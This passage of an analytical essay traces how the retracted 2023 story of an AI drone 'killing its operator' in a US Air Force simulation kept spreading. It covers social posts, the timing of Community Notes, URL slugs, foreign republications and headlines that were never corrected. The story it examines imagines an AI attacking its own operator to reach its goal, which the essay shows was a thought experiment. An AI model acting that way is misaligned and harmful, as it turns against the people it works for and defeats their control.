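Vice's editors could not correct screenshots of their article. The Instagram post that Dillard checked for Lead Stories, dated 2 June, used a screenshot of Vice's old headline. A link to the article would have led to the corrected page once Vice updated it.

Reuters found other Instagram posts made after the clarification, with captions such as "Where were you when they took over?" and "Literally, Skynet". Some of the posts it examined showed Vice's first headline, which had no quotation marks around "kills". Vice had added them before the Air Force's denial arrived.

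Tuquero, the PolitiFact writer, checked an Instagram video posted on 2 June, in which a man said that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". The post identified him as Philip DeFranco, a YouTuber who comments on the news. Tuquero could not find the video on DeFranco's own accounts or determine when he made it. DeFranco may well have recorded it before the denial, in which case someone else reposted an outdated clip. Full Fact reported that versions of the story also appeared on Facebook.

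These posts prove that the claim kept circulating after it was corrected, but they are weak evidence of how widely. Fact-checkers look for false posts, so their examples cannot show what proportion of posts were false, and none of the fact-checkers reported how many people saw the Instagram posts.

### Community Notes

Twitter users could write a Community Note correcting a tweet about the story, but the note would appear under the tweet only if enough other users rated it helpful. Until then, hardly anyone except the volunteers who rate notes would see it, so it might never reach the tweet's readers.

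Birdwatch Archive (2023), a site that preserves these notes, has the rating histories of five that said the simulation had not taken place. The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York. The tweets' posting times are decoded from their ID numbers.

| Tweet posted | Note written | Ratings in the archive | Status at 02:12 on 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 19:57 | 2 June, 16:45 | 4 | Never rated helpful |
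| 1 June, 20:21 | 2 June, 13:24 | 4 | Never rated helpful |
| 1 June, 21:28 | 2 June, 13:42 | 10 | Never rated helpful |
| 2 June, 01:30 | 2 June, 05:28 | 29 | Rated helpful at 19:42, then lost that status |
| 2 June, 20:30 | 2 June, 21:48 | 49 | Not yet rated helpful |

Only one of the five notes is known to have qualified to appear. Its author quoted the denial from Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek about half an hour after Vice added it, if Vice's update notes use New York time. The note then took 14 hours to get the 23 ratings it needed. The tweet was 18 hours old by then, and most of the people who would ever see it had probably done so. The note was back at "needs more ratings" by 02:12, so according to this record readers could see it for at most six and a half hours.

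The other early tweets fared worse. Birdwatch Archive has only four ratings for a note on a tweet that had already been up for 17 hours, and another of its records is similar. The note with ten ratings stated the correction plainly: "No system was trained, no simulation was run."

All five records have the same time for their last status, 02:12, which is probably when Twitter compiled the data, so notes could have appeared later. The last note in the table is the most likely to have done so, because 35 of its 49 ratings came after 02:12. Its tweet is also the most telling of the five, because someone posted it about nine hours after Vice had put Hamilton's admission in its headline, and the note's author still thought the tweet needed correcting.

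An earlier volunteer had repeated the error while trying to correct a worse one. The volunteer's note told readers that nobody had really died, but it also said that "this was a simulated test" and linked to Vice. Birdwatch Archive shows that another user had rated the note by 6:43 PM New York time on 1 June, so Vice's article must have been online by then. If Vice's own notes use New York time, the article stood for at least six hours without the denial.

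Vice then rewrote the article, and by the next day another volunteer was linking to the same page as proof that "There was no simulation". The earlier note now cites a source that contradicts it.

Other volunteers wrote notes citing Insider's article for Hamilton's admission and the Guardian's for the denial. Six of the eight archived notes denying that the simulation took place linked to Vice, Insider or the Guardian. The newsrooms deserve some credit for this, because their revised articles gave people correcting the story elsewhere a source they needed.

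### Old words in new links

The links were less helpful because they kept wording from the uncorrected stories. The words in a web address, known as the URL slug, usually come from an article's first headline, and editors often keep them when they change the headline. The address of Vice's corrected article still contains "goes rogue kills human operator". The War Zone's address still contains "went full terminator", although its headline now includes "Thought Experiment". The links in the Community Notes show that Insider and the Guardian also kept slugs from their first versions. The volunteer who wrote that no simulation was run therefore followed that statement with links to Vice and the Guardian whose wording suggested that one had been.

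Editors have a good reason to leave a slug alone, because changing it can break every link people have already shared unless the site redirects the old address. Readers who try to return to the story through a broken link could miss the correction. Nobody has measured whether readers of this story noticed the slugs. Slugs probably matter less than headlines, although someone who sees a bare link in a message may read nothing else.

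### Copies that nobody corrected

A newsroom's correction does not automatically reach the outlets that have rewritten or reposted its work. SEE Check found that dozens of outlets in the Balkans ran the story, many of them relying on the Guardian. Some left the simulation out of their headlines. One headline read only "AI killed its operator", and the Serbian site B92 began its headline with "THIS IS SCARY".

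Other outlets did pass on the correction. SEE Check names 11 that included the Air Force's denial and two that also carried Hamilton's clarification. Another two included the information under headlines that still presented the attack as real; one said a drone had "attacked its own troops". The fact-checkers gave examples rather than counting every article, so these figures don't show what share of the region's coverage included the correction.

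They also found that the Bosnian site Klix, the Croatian edition of N1 and Nova S had published the denial or clarification as a new article and left the old one online without it. Regular visitors might have seen both, but anyone who reached the first article through an old link or a search would see only the original claim. In North Macedonia, Sloboden Pecat's article, which cites the Guardian, still had the headline *US military drone controlled by AI kills operator during simulation* in April 2024.

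The conservative American site The Western Journal handled the story the same way. Its first article, *Skynet*, had no correction when an archive copied it in May 2024. The text came from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which offers its work free to any legitimate publisher with a large audience, so an error in it can spread to sites that never check it. The follow-up, *Air Force Colonel Denies AI Drone Killed Pilot*, opens accurately but then retells the drone's attack at length, calls it "very frightening news" and only afterwards explains that Hamilton withdrew the story. It says the original report "broke" the week before but doesn't mention that The Western Journal had run it.

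The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr was more open about its part. Its *Δολοφόνος AI drone που δεν σκότωσε* ("Killer AI drone that did not kill", 2023) appeared on 3 June and opens by telling readers that the site had republished Insider's article the day before. But the correction mistranslates Stefanek, who had called Hamilton's comments "anecdotal". In the Greek, she says they were not meant for publication, which sounds as if he had revealed a secret. The writer then raises the possibility that the test did happen and the government was covering it up, before admitting that there is no evidence for this. The correction could easily leave readers more suspicious than before.

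iGuRu.gr also links to a second Guardian article, dated 2 June, with "colonel misspoke drone killing pilot" in its address. The Guardian, then, seems to have reported Hamilton's reversal separately as well as adding the denial to its first article. That gave the correction a headline of its own and a chance of reaching people who would never reopen the old page.

### Headlines that are still there

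Years later, several English-language sites still had the claim in their headlines. The worst is TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which was unchanged in May 2026. Someone who saw only that headline would think a real person had died. The article includes Stefanek's denial, but not Hamilton's admission that he misspoke. It calls the two accounts "conflicting stories", so readers don't learn that the dispute between Hamilton and the Air Force ended on 2 June 2023.

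Tom's Hardware still had "Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator" in its headline in August 2026. The writer reported the denial near the top and then cast doubt on it, arguing that officials have reversed themselves over much smaller matters. But one reader commented that "none of this happened", and another linked to a discussion of the claim on a sceptics' forum.

In March 2026, BroBible's headline, *AI Military Drone Attacks Its Human Operator*, still stated the attack as fact. In April, the site RSN still had a repost of Davis's Insider article under the headline *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*, which Insider had replaced nearly three years earlier. A post on the forum Slashdot with Vice's first headline was still up in May 2024. The Daily Wire still had the headline *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* in June 2026. That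 headline attributes the claim, but "USAF Chief" makes a colonel sound like the head of the Air Force.

New readers can come across the claim in a headline that is still online, but that isn't evidence that many do. Most people who opened these pages probably did so in the first few days.

### Does seeing a correction change minds?

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert tested whether people stop relying on information after reading a correction. Volunteers read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one told some of the volunteers that the closet had been empty. Even people who remembered the correction often still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The drone story also gave readers a vivid chain of cause and effect, which is easy to remember after its factual basis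 has been withdrawn.

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles under misleading or accurate headlines and found that the misleading ones affected what readers remembered and inferred. This is a reason to doubt that the denial in TweakTown's text makes up for the headline above it.

Corrections are still worth making. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found that corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet that made the mistake. None of these experiments used the drone story, so they can suggest how its readers reacted but can't provide the missing numbers.

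### Was the correction ignored?

Alex Hollings wrote in Sandboxx that the correction had "gone largely ignored" while the original story continued to drive traffic. He also described a flood of posts on Twitter, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube that presented the story as fact, which fits what the fact-checkers found. He gave no figures for any of these claims.

Many newsrooms changed their articles after the correction or, like Jalopnik, published new ones, so the press did not ignore it. Fact-checkers in several countries also took up the story. In Taiwan, a reply on the volunteer fact-checking site Cofacts passed on Hamilton's statement from the British technology site The Register and explained in Chinese what a thought experiment is. A colonel taking back a story about a killer drone was itself news, and many corrections get far less attention.

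Jack Shanahan, the retired general, was more careful, telling DefenseScoop that the quick retractions had helped but that "the damage was done". He seems to have meant mainly distrust, because he said wary people responded to the retraction by thinking that "it could have happened".

They may have reacted that way even after seeing the correction. Hamilton's clarification described the outcome as plausible, so a person could read it, accept it and still be just as worried about armed drones. That person would be wrong only if they still thought the Air Force had seen it happen. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, worried that the story's spread might have complicated the Pentagon's efforts to explain how it was handling AI.

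Wood (2023), writing in the defence publication War on the Rocks at the end of June, also thought the damage was done, and said critics of autonomous weapons had used the story to point out the dangers of such systems. But Wood told readers that the story had been retracted a day after it appeared, so anyone who first heard of it from Wood got the claim and the correction together.

Not all later writers have been so careful. Asia Times listed "the 2023 US Air Force simulation" and drone attacks in Libya in 2020 as two scenarios that raise questions about autonomous weapons turning on people. An analyst who relied on that article would mistake a test that never took place for a precedent. Undark wrote more cautiously that Hamilton seemed to describe a simulation. In the military news outlet The War Horse, Stratton and Kehrt introduced the story as "an unnerving scenario" but then recounted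 the killing in the plain past tense.

One of these four later pieces clearly treats the simulation as a real event, but four articles are far too few to estimate how often the mistake recurs.
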